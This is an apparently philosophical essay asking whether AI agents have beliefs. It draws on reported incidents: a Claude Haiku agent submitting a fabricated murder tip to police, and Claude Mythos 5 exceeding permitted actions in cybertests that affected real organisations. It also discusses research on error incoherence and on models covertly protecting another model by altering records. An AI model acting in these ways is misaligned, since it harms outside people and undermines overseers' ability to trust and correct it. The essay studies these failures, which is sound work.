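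Anthropic tried this by editing the record of a run by Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model Anthropic was testing acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway. So its belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the attack, unless it still thought a simulation more likely than not. Without the experiment, most people would probably have accepted the false belief as the full explanation.

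Nobody has published a similar experiment on the false tip, though one would need only an offline copy of the page. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations, built tools that block the actions it found, and started changing its training. Turning off internet access works under all four explanations, because an agent without it can't send the police anything, whatever it believes, but retraining works only if Anthropic knows what it is trying to remove.

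According to Park's Korean summary of Anthropic's report (2026), Anthropic thinks it could also have avoided some of the failures by spelling out what the agents were allowed to do. But users give agents vague instructions every day, so Anthropic doesn't rely on clear instructions alone.

### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

We ascribe beliefs to the agent in all but the last of these explanations. According to *interpretationism*, we are right to do so if the ascriptions explain its behaviour well, and there is no further question about whether it "really" has those beliefs. Dennett's account of the intentional stance and Davidson's account of charity are versions of this view.

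Ascribing beliefs to a system explains its behavior well only if it does so better than simpler descriptions do. One simple description of Haiku is that it fills in any form it finds with plausible text. This predicts the false tip. It also predicts that Haiku would review a restaurant on another page, although it has never eaten anything. If it would do both in the same way, we gain nothing by ascribing beliefs about a murder to it. If it would write the review but balk at posing as a witness, we need to say that it grasps some difference between the two, and ascribing beliefs begins to help explain its behavior.

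In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They treat the two separately, and think language models clearly have the representations. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The model learned to make legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe to guess from the model's internal states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

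Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have dispositions to act. They ask whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. The way models behave in games suggests that they can make fairly rich plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive, and one false tip from one run adds little to it.

Sceptics doubt that models even have representations, objecting that they have only received text, that they are "stochastic parrots" which only predict the next word, or that they rely on memorised answers and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject all three arguments. The Othello model is good evidence against the last two, at least in its own case. It was trained only to predict moves, yet it kept track of the board, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The objection about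 text is harder to answer with a board game, because a list of legal moves completely determines the position, and no amount of text can do that for what happened on a street in Philadelphia.

Goldstein and Levinstein also mention a more direct argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that language models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The false tip is a problem for inferring a model's beliefs directly from what it writes. Haiku clearly stated "I recall seeing someone", but nobody thinks it believed it had been standing on that street.

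Other critics accept that an agent's behaviour may be easy to explain in terms of beliefs, but deny that this is enough for it to have them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation anyone could have in a given time. We could predict its replies well by treating it as intelligent, but it would only be looking them up, and Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. An interpretationist can reply that no such machine could fit in the universe. This is true, but an interpretationist who says so concedes that a system's inner workings matter to how we should explain its behaviour.

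But looking only inside the model wouldn't be enough either. A probe might find a state in Haiku that is active whenever a website is fake, but we couldn't call it a belief without knowing how it affects what the agent does. The same is true of Claude's unwritten suspicion that it was being tested. If the state in Haiku is a belief that the website is fake, switching it on should make the agent more careless about what it submits.

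There may also be no answer. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that language models are so unlike other minds that our ordinary concepts neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply to them. This would matter less than it seems for preventing more false tips, since Anthropic would still need to know whether the agent would send another and what would stop it.

### Running the same task many times

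A customer who gets 11 cents from the lemonade stand when she should have got 13 can't tell whether the boy always gives 11. Suppose one boy gives 11 cents every time, and another gives 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Both are off by two cents with every customer, so their average squared error is the same, 4. The first boy's error is systematic, while the second boy's is all scatter, because he gives 13 on average.

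Statisticians separate the two with a formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their average. The boy who always gives 11 has a bias² of 4 and a variance of 0, while the other boy has a bias² of 0 and a variance of 4.

An agent's actions aren't numbers, but we can list all the things it might do and write a 1 next to the one it did and a 0 next to the rest. Suppose that the right thing to do with the police form is to leave it unsent, and that two agents each try the task 100 times and get it right 10 times. Agent A sends a false tip in all of the other 90 runs. Agent B makes six different mistakes, 15 times each: it sends a blank form, reports a broken link, and so on. A wrong action differs from the right one in two places on the list, so its squared error is 2, and both agents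 have an average error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The formula divides it up very differently:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 6 × 0.15² = 0.945 |
| Variance | 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18 | 1.8 − 0.945 = 0.855 |
| Share of the error that is scatter | 10% | 47.5% |

It makes sense to ask what A believes about police forms, and a single correction might fix nearly everything, whereas correcting any one of B's mistakes would leave five others.

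Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the share of error due to scatter, which they call *error-incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a different distance measure than the table does, but squared distances gave similar results.

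The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to models being erratic on harder questions, which take longer.

Making a model bigger didn't reliably make its mistakes more consistent. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes of every kind, and on easy questions the remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they tended to be less consistent, though this result was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that their aim improved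 faster than their ability to move steadily towards the target.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But this is little use to an agent on a live website, which can't submit a form to the police repeatedly and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a reasonable guess from their data, but the models they tested are all older than Haiku 4.5, and the tasks had known right answers and well-chosen aims. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Developers do sometimes reward the wrong thing, as when Google's models learned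 to take shortcuts to earn rewards.

### Rare failures

Using this measure to look for hidden aims has another problem. Suppose an agent sends a false tip in one run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the rest. All its failures are identical, but the formula counts 99% of its error as scatter. Whenever an agent makes only one kind of mistake, the share of its error counted as scatter equals the share of runs that go right.

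Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond what the test allowed, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Even if it had done the same thing in all nine, 79% of the error (34/43) would count as scatter.

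Hägele and colleagues could answer that this is correct, because the runs all began in the same way and an agent with a stable aim ought to have pursued it every time. It would be more accurate to say that the 43 runs had no single aim in common. But an agent might settle on an aim by chance early in a run and then pursue it consistently for hundreds of steps. Nine agents that each did this would be as dangerous as nine people with a plan, even if the other 34 were harmless. If anything here has beliefs, perhaps it is the agent in a single run rather than the model behind all of them.

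So besides counting how often an agent fails, one has to read the runs in which it failed, to see whether it kept going when something blocked it, and change the task to see what makes the failure more common. According to Park, Anthropic already runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour.

### Missing an aim and inventing one

Deciding that an erratic agent has no beliefs or aims, and so not looking for any, could be a serious mistake. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that pursue a motivation of their own against their users' instructions, for example by protecting another model. An agent might do this by altering records in one run, hiding a change to some code in another, and mislabelling a transcript in a third. These would look like three unrelated mistakes, and we would get a lot of scatter from the formula. We would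 notice that all three protected the same model only if we asked what the agent was trying to achieve.

The best practical argument for ascribing beliefs and desires to AI systems is that doing so lets us recognise when different actions serve the same goal, and expect the next action to serve it too. Blocking one action won't stop an agent with a goal, because it will look for another way to reach it.

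The opposite mistake is to see a plan in random actions. This is easy to do, because anyone who looks through enough of them will find a few that seem to serve some purpose, which is why Cherniak's conditions for belief exclude creatures that behave at random. A developer who decided that Haiku wanted to obstruct a murder investigation might spend months training away a hostility to the police that never existed, while the agent went on inventing restaurant reviews, insurance claims and job references.

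Missing a real aim is usually a worse mistake than seeing one that isn't there, because an agent with an aim may adapt to the safeguards against it, while random failures don't. This justifies checking for an aim but not assuming one. Anyone who suspects a plan should say what it is and predict what the agent will do in new runs before looking at them. If the agent protects the other model again by a fourth method, the suspicion was right. If it does nothing like that in a thousand attempts, the earlier behavior was probably noise. Running this experiment guards against both mistakes and is much less of a burden than making either one.

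### Was the tip a lie?

On the usual definition, people lie when they say something they believe is false and intend someone else to believe it. So only a system with beliefs can lie. Sinkewicz's headline, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026), rightly uses "fabricates" rather than "lies". Haiku fabricated an eyewitness account in the sense that it wrote one when there had been no eyewitness. To show that it lied, we would also need to know what it believed and what it wanted the police to believe.

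Suppose a police officer is showing a new colleague how the tip form works. She types "I saw a man in a red hat near the shop" and accidentally presses submit. Her department receives a false tip, but she hasn't lied, even though she knows she saw no such man. If Anthropic is right that Haiku was only producing example content, its tip was like hers, except that Haiku submitted it on purpose.

One way to find out whether the agent was lying would be to tell it that nobody will read the form. A liar would then have no reason to make up a story, but an agent that only wanted to complete an example task would write the same tip as before. One could also tell the agent that the police ignore vague tips. If it wanted them to believe its tip, it would add details.

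People use words like "lie" loosely when they write about machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains the break-ins during the security tests by saying, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." The word "lied" is a figure of speech here, because nobody can lie by accident and a misconfigured network has no beliefs to misrepresent. But "the model believed it" might be literally true, and Anthropic's experiment with the edited record tested how much such a belief would explain.

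The Philadelphia police said, more carefully, that the model had "submitted false information". That is true whether Haiku believed something false, wanted something it shouldn't have, or believed nothing at all, and the police didn't need to claim more than that to complain to Anthropic.
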